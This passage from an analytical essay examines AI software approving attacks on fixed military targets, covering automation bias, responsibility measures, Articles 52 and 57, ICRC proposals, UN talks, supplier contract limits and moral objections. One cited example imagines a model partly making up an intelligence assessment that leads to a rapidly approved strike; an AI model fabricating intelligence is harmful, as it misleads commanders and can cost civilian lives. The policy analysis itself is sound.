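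The 2026 war with Iran raised the same concern on a larger scale. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and had struck more than 13,000 by the 38th, according to a White House count that Klare reports. That is an average of about 340 a day. Retired General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said that Central Command had built a system that could handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality". In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

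These figures don't prove that approval in Iran was nominal. If 20 officers had divided 1,000 targets among themselves over an eight-hour shift, they could have spent just under ten minutes on each, and 63 officers could have spent half an hour. Staff had probably also examined many of Iran's fixed sites long before the war began, in which case outdated work was a greater danger than haste. To judge whether approval was nominal, one would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how often they rejected one.

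Automation bias can reduce human approval to a formality even when there is plenty of time. Probasco and colleagues warn that untrained users may accept a machine's answer against their own judgement. They cite research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. This is relevant to Maven because a language model can produce a fluent reason for each target it proposes. The ICRC adds that people are especially likely to over-rely on a machine when its output fits their expectations. This may be a particular problem with well-characterised targets. If the file has described a site as a missile base for years, an analyst has little reason to question software that gives the same answer.

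In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) expects speed and automation bias to reinforce each other. In her example, a model partly makes up an intelligence assessment, the assessment leads to a targeting recommendation, and a person approves the recommendation in seconds. She also argues that AI produces more data than people can process. That is a reason to limit how many targets each person reviews, which a requirement for human approval doesn't do by itself.

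### How much the approver contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure a person's contribution to an outcome. Suppose an observer knows how the software labelled an object but not what the operator decided. If the observer can always predict from the label whether the operator attacked, the operator has added nothing. If the label is no help in predicting it, the outcome was entirely up to the operator. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final choice to a person, the formula is:

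human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome (attack or no attack) and Y is the software's label. H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The operator's share is H(Z|Y) divided by H(Z). If hypothetical software labels half of all objects as targets, an operator who always follows it has a share of zero. An operator who overrules 1 per cent of its "target" labels and 1 per cent of its "not a target" labels has a share of about 8 per cent. Overruling 10 per cent of each raises the share to about 47 per cent.

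Douer and Meyer apply the model to a simplified weapon that must distinguish targets from objects that resemble them. The software and the operator each observe a different property of the object, and the operator makes the final decision. Each one's ability to discriminate is the number of standard deviations between the average target and the average lookalike on the property it observes. The operator's share falls below 20 per cent when the software discriminates more than twice as well as the operator, and is close to zero when it discriminates more than three times as well. The result is the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only stop it, although the model ignores the time the operator has to act.

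The operators' small influence on outcomes is a problem for anyone who accepts that the software is better at recognising targets but still wants human approval as a safeguard. The operators in Douer and Meyer's model are perfectly rational and know how reliable the software is, so they follow it because it is usually right, not out of laziness or automation bias. Douer and Meyer conclude that "human in the loop" policies can mislead, and that operators may take the blame for outcomes they barely influenced.

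In the model, a person who approves attacks contributes significantly if they have information the software lacks or are better at choosing what to do. Their share also rises when they weigh the consequences very differently from the software's designers. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the software discriminates three times as well as the operator. The operator's share is below 10 per cent when both require similar evidence before an attack, but rises to between 40 and 50 per cent when their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. An officer who cares much more than the designers about avoiding civilian deaths could therefore have a real influence, even with excellent software.

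However, a large share doesn't mean that the person is a good safeguard. An operator who overruled the software at random would have a large share and make the results worse. An operator might also save many lives by intervening in one case in a hundred, because the target was a school, and still have a small share. ResQu measures influence, so it can reveal an approver who changes nothing, but it doesn't measure whether an approver's changes are improvements.

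*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports an experiment that tested the model by having participants classify items with the help of software of varying accuracy. Their measured share of responsibility was mostly close to the model's prediction. The exception was less accurate participants with an accurate system, who relied on it less than they should have, the opposite of automation bias. The participants weren't approving attacks at the end of a long shift, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always defer to machines.

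### More strikes at a lower error rate

Software that makes fewer mistakes per strike could still cause more wrongful strikes if it lets a force attack more targets. In a hypothetical campaign, people approve 1,000 strikes, of which 2 per cent, or 20, are wrongful. If software approved the attacks instead, and the force carried out 3,000 strikes with a 1 per cent error rate, 30 would be wrongful. To keep the number at 20, the software's error rate would have to be about 0.67 per cent.

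Whether this counts against delegation depends on what would have happened to the other 2,000 targets. If people would eventually have approved strikes on all 3,000 at their usual error rate, they would have made 60 wrongful strikes, and the software has prevented 30 of them. If the force attacks the extra targets only because approval has become quick and easy, delegation has caused the increase.

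The objection about scale is much stronger against software that may approve attacks on factories or offices than against software restricted to silos and large fixed radars. A country has a limited number of silos and large radars, so software restricted to them can't expand a campaign very far. The White House's count for Iran, by contrast, included about 1,450 industrial targets, nearly as many as the 1,500 air-defence targets. Klare reports that Maven, combined with a language model, can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes.

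Requiring human approval doesn't necessarily limit the number of strikes. The Pentagon says people made the decisions in the Iran campaign, which still moved very fast. Approval slows a campaign only if the force gives each reviewer a manageable number of targets and accepts the delay when there aren't enough reviewers.

### When communications fail

The case for letting a weapon attack without approval just before impact is strongest when nobody can reach it. Devitt and colleagues describe communications in conflict zones as volatile and intermittent. If the rules required that approval, a weapon that lost contact would have to abandon its attack, and an enemy could protect a site by cutting the link.

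A person can approve an attack on a fixed target before launch. A cruise missile given the coordinates of an approved radar station can reach it without further contact. The risk of losing communications is therefore a reason to approve the attack earlier, not to leave the decision to software. A person can't approve the specific target in advance when a weapon has to search for mobile launchers.

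A force that loses its link to a weapon can no longer call off the attack if civilians arrive. The person who approves the attack should therefore decide in advance what the weapon does if the link fails, and how long the approval remains valid. A commander might let a strike on an isolated radar continue but require a strike on a building in a town to break off.

A harder case is a silo that appears to be preparing to launch when the local unit has lost contact with headquarters. Lowrance and colleagues suggest giving officers at different levels of command the authority to approve attacks, to avoid delays, and this would also help here. If a crew is available to fire a missile, the crew could make the decision, provided that their commander has given them the authority and the necessary information beforehand. Software would have to decide only if no authorised person could reach the weapon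 and waiting would be worse than a mistaken attack. This should rarely happen with a fixed target.

### The machine veto

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight if targeting moves at machine speed. It calls on governments to agree which judgements should remain human, and to use the same AI technology to improve oversight. One way to improve oversight with AI is a machine veto, which adds a check but leaves the decision with a person.

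Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose MinAI, short for "minimally-just" AI. A person chooses the target. If the weapon then detects an unexpected protected object or behaviour, such as a Red Cross symbol or a signal of surrender, it vetoes the attack and follows a failsafe instruction instead. Its makers could also program in the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites. The veto applies only to the unexpected, so if people knew about a clinic near the target and decided during targeting that the attack was lawful, the clinic alone wouldn't trigger it.

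Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with MaxAI, their term for systems such as Arkin's "ethical governor", which would assess whether a proposed attack was permissible under the laws of war and the rules of engagement. MaxAI has to reason about proportionality and resolve conflicts between rules, and an error could lead it to approve a wrongful attack. MinAI needs only a short list of things to avoid, and it can't start an attack. It would also keep working after the weapon lost contact with its operators.

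If a person wrongly vetoes an attack on a fixed target, the force usually loses only a weapon and some time, because it can check the site and try again.

The veto will also miss some protected objects. Devitt and colleagues point out that darkness, dust or cloud can hide a red cross or crescent, that an infrared sensor may not pick out a coloured marking, and that some medical facilities are in tents or other buildings. A list of protected locations would help with established hospitals, but not with newly opened clinics.

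Even an unreliable machine veto can be very useful if its mistakes are independent of the person's. In a hypothetical example, a person wrongly approves attacks on 2 per cent of the protected sites they review, and the machine wrongly passes 5 per cent of them. If these errors are independent, then out of 10,000 protected sites the person would approve attacks on 200, and the machine would stop all but 10 of those attacks.

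People might take less care if they knew that a machine would check their work. If the two checks were independent and the machine missed 5 per cent of mistakes, the person would have to approve attacks on 40 per cent of protected sites to cancel the benefit, because 5 per cent of 40 per cent is 2 per cent, the rate without a veto. If the machine missed half of the person's mistakes, a rise in the person's error rate from 2 to 4 per cent would be enough.

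A second check adds almost nothing if it relies on the same faulty record as the first. Suppose the target database still lists a clinic as the barracks it used to be. The person approves the attack because of that record, and the machine finds no conflict because it consults the same one. If the machine passes 95 per cent of the sites that the person has wrongly approved, 190 out of 200 such mistakes remain. In Minab, where early findings point to an outdated record, a commander's approval didn't prevent the strike on the school.

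An officer who sees only the software's label and the image it used isn't an independent check on its recommendation. The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can compare the output with another source of information. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that analysts search some images without any cues from the software, to find targets it has missed. To find false positives, armed forces could similarly have an analyst label a sample of sites before seeing the software's label. They could also include known civilian sites in an exercise and count how many the approvers reject.

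## Legal limits on delegating attacks against objects

Most of the rules on attacking objects come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 defines the objects an attacker may strike, and Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but customary law contains very similar rules. Neither article mentions software. A person can make some of the judgements the articles require before anyone switches on a weapon or an approval system, but others depend on facts that nobody can know until the weapon arrives.

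### Articles 52 and 57 applied to a silo, a warehouse and a bridge

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. When in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. The ICRC takes "feasible" to mean practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. They must also cancel an unlawful attack and, when several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

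A missile silo in open country passes the first test by its nature. Analysts can establish this years ahead, and it remains true while the silo is in service. But if the enemy has removed the missiles and filled in the shaft, the silo may fail the second test because destroying it may offer no definite advantage. An attack would then be unlawful even though the site was built for war. An approval given in advance therefore assumes that the silo still works, and somebody has to confirm this with recent information. Staff can measure the distance to the nearest farm and choose a weapon beforehand, but they can't know whether a road crew will be working beside the fence on the day.

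A warehouse where the enemy keeps ammunition is a military objective only because of how it is used. Analysts can record its construction, neighbours and usual working hours in advance, but not whether it will hold ammunition next Thursday. If trucks take the last shells away overnight, the building is a civilian object by morning, though it looks the same from above. The ICRC says that attackers may not classify such objects in advance, because they must keep checking what a proposed target is. A database entry that marks the warehouse as approved is therefore only a provisional finding, and if the latest information leaves real doubt, the presumption of civilian use applies.

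The proportionality judgement is also harder for the warehouse than for the silo. Workers come and go by shift, so the expected harm at noon may be many times the harm at midnight. The ammunition that makes the warehouse a lawful target may also explode and damage the houses around it, so the staff need to know whether any is inside and roughly how much.

A bridge can qualify as a military objective by location if holding the crossing matters to the fighting nearby, by purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, or by use while their convoys are crossing. Purpose is the hardest to judge ahead of time because it depends on what the enemy intends. The advantage of destroying the bridge may disappear within an hour if an approaching column turns off or engineers open a second crossing upstream.

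Other facts about the bridge are stable. Staff can find out beforehand which pipes and cables it carries and how many people depend on them. The ICRC says that attackers must count any indirect harm that is reasonably foreseeable and that the attack would cause, with no fixed limit of time or distance. This assessment should include harm like the loss of water that followed the attack on the Raqqa bridge. Staff can also compare several bridges on the same supply line and choose the one whose loss would endanger the fewest civilians, although they can't know in advance whether a bus will be on it.

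People can complete nearly all of the Article 52 assessment of the silo before the attack, and reliably identifying it with recognition software resolves much of the question of whether it is a lawful target. Whether the warehouse or the bridge is a lawful target can remain uncertain until the last moment, and correctly identifying the object as a warehouse or a bridge does little to resolve this. Proportionality depends on current facts for all three objects, but least for the isolated silo.

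### The ICRC's argument for a limit to objects military by nature

The ICRC's case for restricting autonomous weapons begins with its view that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Because no human intervenes after activation, the user must make that judgment when activating the weapon, without knowing which object it will strike.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. The ICRC considers each strike a separate attack that starts when the user activates the weapon, and compares this with a landmine treaty that applies several rules at the moment soldiers lay a mine. On this view, the user must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the weapon's area and period of operation. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

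The number of objects a user must assess grows quickly. If a hypothetical weapon can strike four times in an area with 30 objects that match its target profile, the user must assess all 30, since any of them could be among the four struck. Vehicles that match the profile may also drive into the area later. The ICRC concludes that the user can make these assessments only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

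Its proposed limit on targets follows from this. An object's legal status must be likely to stay the same between activation and strike. This is broadly true of radars, warships and tanks, but not of objects that are military by use, purpose or location. Objects military by nature are also easier to distinguish from civilian ones. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to recognise the sonar signature and shape of a military submarine, which is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one. A weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

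The remaining limits follow mainly from proportionality and precautions. A user who doesn't know where a strike will happen can't estimate the civilian harm there, so the ICRC wants attacks confined to places without civilians and limited in time, area and number of strikes. The user must also be able to work out the military advantage. In the ICRC's example, a force sends loitering weapons against several radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system. The force may judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack, but only because the attack is a finite event with defined limits.

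The duty to take precautions requires a way to stop an attack. The ICRC wants a person, to the maximum extent feasible, to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it. Where this isn't possible, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself. A self-deactivation feature alone doesn't fulfil the user's duty. The law may also require a commander to choose another weapon, if feasible, that allows a person to intervene or leaves time for a warning.

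The ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons outright, and it says weapons that incorporate machine learning are likely examples. It is most concerned about those whose functioning can change after activation. Such a ban could rule out a system for recognising silos, regardless of the type of target. Engineers can freeze a trained classifier so that it doesn't change in use, but they may still be unable to explain why it labels one image as a silo and another as a grain store. Supporters of delegation would have to show that testing makes the classifier's errors predictable enough.

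Earlier treaties provide models for most of these limits. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single object. The ICRC also argues that its limit on targets matches current practice, since armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles, radars, warships and similar objects, and mostly where there are no civilians.

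The ICRC interprets rules that already bind states as imposing a duty to assess every possible strike, but it acknowledges that states disagree about what those rules require. It wants a treaty to add the limit to objects that are military by nature.

### A weapon sent to one chosen building

Most of this reasoning depends on the user not knowing what the weapon will hit, so it applies much less to a weapon sent to one building. If a commander chooses the warehouse and a crew fires a missile at its coordinates, there is only one possible target, and the crew can predict the time of impact to within minutes. The commander must still allow for changes during the flight, as with any long-range missile. The ICRC doesn't count such a missile as autonomous, so its rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would not prevent this attack, even though the warehouse is military only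 by use.

The result changes if the missile carries an image of the warehouse and can divert to a nearby building that matches the image better. The commander would then have to assess every similar building within reach, and the ICRC's argument would apply in full. If the missile could respond to a failed match only by abandoning its attack, there would be no new targets to assess.

A weapon that circles the chosen warehouse and strikes when trucks arrive is harder to classify. A person has picked the building, but the weapon's sensors determine when it attacks, and the trucks that trigger it may be civilian. The ICRC's concern about unknown circumstances therefore applies even though the building is known. Time limits and a live link to a supervisor would help more than limits on target types, because the uncertainty is about who is there and what they are doing.

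The chair of the UN expert group on these weapons drew the same distinction at one of the group's last meetings, according to an automatically generated UN transcript. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Only the second clearly makes the weapon autonomous. A building that a commander has picked seems to belong with the first. But the chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It is unclear how this applies to a missile whose crew has switched off its search mode and given it one address.

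Neither approach covers the case in which software approves an attack on the warehouse and an ordinary missile carries it out. The ICRC's proposed limit depends on how a weapon finds its target, so it doesn't apply to the approval of fixed targets, where delegating the decision is much more dangerous for the warehouse than for the silo. A treaty meant to prevent this would have to bar software from approving attacks on objects that are military because of their use, whatever weapon carries them out. Existing law partly addresses this, since the people who plan and decide on the attack must verify the target, and they breach Article 57 if nobody has done so when it was feasible.

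### The argument that existing law is sufficient

The United States and Russia are among the states that oppose a new treaty because they consider existing law sufficient, bdnews24 (2026) reported in March. In its *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon holds that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on people, because an object can't have obligations. On this view, a weapon need not be able to make legal judgements, but the person who uses it must make them, taking into account what the weapon can and can't do.

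In *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that people can make the necessary judgements before launch, for example by setting the required certainty about a target and the acceptable risk of civilian harm. A commander could thus approve a strike on a radar on condition that the latest image still shows the antenna and no vehicles near it. The commander would still decide which facts justify an attack, and the software would check whether they hold.

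Russia told a preparatory meeting for the 2026 Review Conference that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye expressed a narrower reservation at the expert group. Its delegate says in the United Nations transcript that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

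The ICRC agrees that the law binds people, and that people using an autonomous weapon must make their legal judgements before activating it. But it disputes how far they can rely on those judgements, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues while the attack is under way.

The words "if it becomes apparent" in that duty are hard to read as excusing a commander who doesn't look again at a fixed object before launch, because the commander must also do everything feasible to verify the target, and there is usually time for another check. On a strict reading, the duty arises only when someone learns of the problem, so a commander with no view of the target would breach nothing when a family walks in, which would give commanders a reason not to look. Relying on advance judgement is much easier to defend when a further check is impossible, for example because the enemy has cut communications.

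Opponents of new rules are right that Article 52 does not limit attacks to objects that are military by nature. A warehouse full of ammunition is a lawful target, and using an autonomous weapon doesn't make the attack unlawful. For fixed targets, however, a ban would create little risk of replacing accurate autonomous strikes with cruder attacks, because a commander can have people verify the warehouse and then send an ordinary guided missile to its location. The ban would mainly stop commanders from letting a weapon search for warehouses.

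### National and alliance rules

American policy regulates the weapon and its approval process more than the type of target. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

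Under the directive, a missile sent to a silo, warehouse or bridge that an operator has chosen needs no senior review for autonomy, but a weapon that would search for silos by itself normally does. The directive leaves the choice between the silo and the warehouse to the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander, and doesn't limit either weapon to objects that are military by nature. The revision that the President ordered in June 2026 could change any of this.

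So far, Congress has mainly added oversight. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive. The act does not specify which targets software may approve. The later Senate committee draft would make the directive's standard of human judgement harder for a future Secretary to drop.

The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, is more restrictive. It would forbid the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. It would also bar the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or to carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The rule on killing would require a person to authorise an autonomous attack on a crewed radar. How much it would change for fixed targets depends on whether signing a list of sites counts as authorisation.

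Britain also relies on a general standard. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include lawfulness, human responsibility, traceability, reliability and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Software that recognises silos could meet these principles if its makers tested it well and a commander took responsibility for it. Neither Britain nor NATO has specified in these standards whether a person must examine each fixed target.

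### The United Nations negotiations

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Its expert group worked from a draft that the chair revised over several years. The December 2025 version, CCW GGE (2025), defined autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does, but specified that a weapon could still count as one if an operator had set the target's parameters. A commander therefore couldn't exempt a weapon from the rules merely by programming a target profile.

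The same version contained the limit to objects that are military by nature, but the limit was gone by July 2026, when the chair circulated the draft final report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that this removal and the absence of a ban on targeting people significantly undermined the text. It proposed a sentence to restore the limit but still urged states to adopt the draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

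The group adopted its report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September, after further cuts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that can't comply. The United States, Russia and others secured changes that weakened the text, which no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

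The chair described the elements more favourably, telling the preparatory meeting that they include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that its use and anticipated effects can be understood in different circumstances (United Nations transcript). This requirement retains part of the ICRC's concern about unpredictable weapons. However, a state could still cite average test results to claim that it understands the effects of its recognition system, without being able to explain why the system applied a particular label. Although the text is non-binding, Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes Washington as still seeking flexibility, including on the exercise of human judgement.

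Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that in October 2026 the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted states to finish within a year. On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and sends its drafts to the full Assembly, voted on a resolution that called for negotiations. In that vote, 163 states were in favour, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus were against, and nine states abstained, among them China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The full Assembly had passed an earlier resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

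Such majorities can't produce a CCW treaty, because the convention's parties decide by consensus and one state can block an agreement. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November Review Conference open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed.

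The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

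The new mandate matters for fixed targets mainly because it gives supporters another chance to restore the limit to objects that are military by nature. States could also use it to say whether approval software is part of a weapon system. Until states agree on and ratify a binding text, the legal limits on attacking the warehouse remain those of Articles 52 and 57, or their customary equivalents for states outside the protocol.

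### Limits that suppliers write into contracts

A software supplier can set its own limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove important for national defence.

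On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as its own contract. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

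OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. According to OpenAI, its contract forbids the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause is therefore only as strict as those rules. Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgement but doesn't require a person to approve every target, so the clause may not cover some attacks. OpenAI has said that the contract ties use of the models to the policies in force when it was signed, which would at least keep a later, looser directive from weakening the contract.

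The contract's wording also determines whether a supplier's limit covers fixed targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons might not stop a model from ranking warehouses, drafting the justification for attacking each one and marking them as approved for an ordinary missile. To prevent that, the contract would have to require a person to review each target before it is approved, and the supplier would need a way to check how the model was used on classified networks. Even then, the limit would apply only to that company's product. A force that only wanted to recognise silos in satellite images could train its own small classifier, without a large language model or its maker's consent.

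## Moral objections when the target is an object

A lawful attack can still be wrong, and some people would object to software approving attacks even if it never broke the law. Philosophers have mostly developed their objections with robots that hunt people in mind. Two examples show how far these objections apply to fixed structures. One is an unmanned hilltop radar operated from a distant base. The other is an army headquarters where 40 officers and clerks work. Both are military objectives, and in both cases software approves the attack without any person judging the site.

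### Dignity

Some opponents believe that a machine should never decide who dies, even if it always picks lawful targets. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow bases his version of this argument on Thomas Nagel's account of the morality of war. Nagel holds that attackers must treat their enemies as persons even while trying to kill them. Part of this is asking whether somebody is a combatant. By asking, attackers acknowledge that the person might have a right not to be attacked, and nobody asks when a machine makes the decision. ICRC (2026) expresses a similar concern about the loss of human judgement in life-and-death decisions.

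The argument doesn't apply to the radar if the label is correct and the site is empty, because there is nobody to respect. It applies in full to the headquarters, where 40 people would die without anyone having considered whether to kill them. Most of them are soldiers, but Nagel's principle protects combatants too.

Sparrow himself gives the best reply. A machine that isn't a moral agent is a tool, so the officer who released it does the killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates is unlikely to know who is there, and a soldier who lays a mine can't know who will set it off. If they can still respect the people they kill, so can an officer who switches on approval software. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a person or a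 machine kills a combatant.

The reply is less convincing for the headquarters than for the cruise missile. The missile officer doesn't know the occupants' names, but somebody has judged that the people in that particular building may be attacked. The officer who switches on the software has judged only that people in buildings of that type may be attacked. A commander who orders troops to attack any headquarters they find makes the same general judgement, but the troops then judge each building themselves.

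Sparrow's own case for a ban relies on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet people regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity. He cites a survey that found strong hostility to robots authorised to kill, and concludes that using them expresses a similar contempt. He concedes that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics would like, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty. It is uncertain whether this convention covers attacks on buildings. People who are appalled by a robot that hunts soldiers may see a missile strike on a headquarters as ordinary bombing, even if an AI approved it.

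### Reasons

According to *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser complain that existing objections tend to depend on shortcomings that engineers might one day fix. They wanted an objection that better engineering couldn't remove, and their own argument grants that a machine could choose targets as well as a good soldier.

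Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare a machine that makes attack decisions with a sociopath who obeys every rule of war but is unmoved by the value of human life. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even if he hit the same targets as a decent soldier. The three infer that it matters whether someone kills for the right reasons. In their view, a machine can't act for reasons at all, because it has no attitude towards the facts it processes, so something is wrong with letting it kill even when the killing is justified. They accept that a machine which made far fewer mistakes might still be the better choice.

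One reply is that a machine can't act for the wrong reasons either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers whether this makes autonomous weapons preferable to ordinary troops, some of whom may kill out of hatred or revenge. James Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) argues that the original argument is unsound. Another reply looks for the reasons in the people behind the machine. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us".

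Looking to the people behind the machine for a reason to attack works well for fixed targets, because somebody has to write the list of target types and will usually have a reason for each one. A commander might list air-defence radars to open a route for aircraft. But the reason may not hold for every site on the list. If the aircraft take another route, destroying the hilltop radar no longer serves a purpose, yet the software will still approve the attack. That would waste a missile, but a similar mistake about the headquarters would kill 40 people after the reason for attacking it had gone.

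The argument has little force when nobody is inside the target. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are concerned with decisions about life and death. Few people would think an engineer demolishing an empty tower needs the right attitude towards it.

### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He considers this the least that attackers owe their enemies, and says grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender.

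Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. The programmers may have warned buyers that this could happen, and they can't control what the machine learns after they hand it over. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose its victims. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to act outside a commander's control but not mature enough to take the blame. He concludes that using such machines would be unethical.

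This objection applies to the radar as well as the headquarters, because it concerns mistakes. If the supposedly unmanned radar turns out to be a weather station with two technicians inside, somebody should answer for their deaths.

However, software that labels structures is much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft. It has no goals of its own, and its makers can stop it from learning once it is in use. Sparrow accepts that a weapon that is autonomous only in that its behaviour isn't fully predictable may be close enough to long-range artillery, where the commander accepts the risk of stray shells and is responsible for where they land. A tested recognition system with a known error rate seems to fit this description, so the commander who uses it can fairly be held responsible.

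Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that someone remains responsible even in Sparrow's case. Adults who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow, as Joseph Kony is for those committed by the child soldiers of his Lord's Resistance Army. They argue that the same is true of people who send out a machine that is nearly but not fully autonomous.

For simpler systems, Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system must be, given its value, the consequences of failure and who would bear them. If a bridge collapses, the builder is to blame if he put too much sand in the concrete, and the driver is to blame if he took a 7-ton truck over a bridge with a posted limit of 5 tons. But if the cause is a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because building a stronger bridge would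 have been a poor use of money.

With targeting software, public authorities would set the standard, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the approved conditions of use. Each would be to blame for deaths caused by their own failures. Simpson and Müller accept that some wrongful deaths would be nobody's fault, though somebody might still owe compensation.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also replies to Sparrow, arguing that the military chain of command can distribute responsibility. But everyone involved may then blame someone else. After a strike on the weather station, the commander might say the software had passed its tests, and the engineers might say they had never tested it on snow-covered sites. Fixed targets allow time to prevent this by requiring a named officer to sign for each target type and set of conditions.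 This would be fair only if the officer understood the test results and was free to refuse.

Human approval doesn't automatically settle who is responsible for a mistaken attack. Sparrow sees a version of this problem when a pilot attacks an object because an AI system has marked it as hostile. Similarly, if an officer approves an attack on a weather station because the software labelled it a radar, it may be unclear who should answer for the mistake.

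### Unoccupied equipment and inhabited objects

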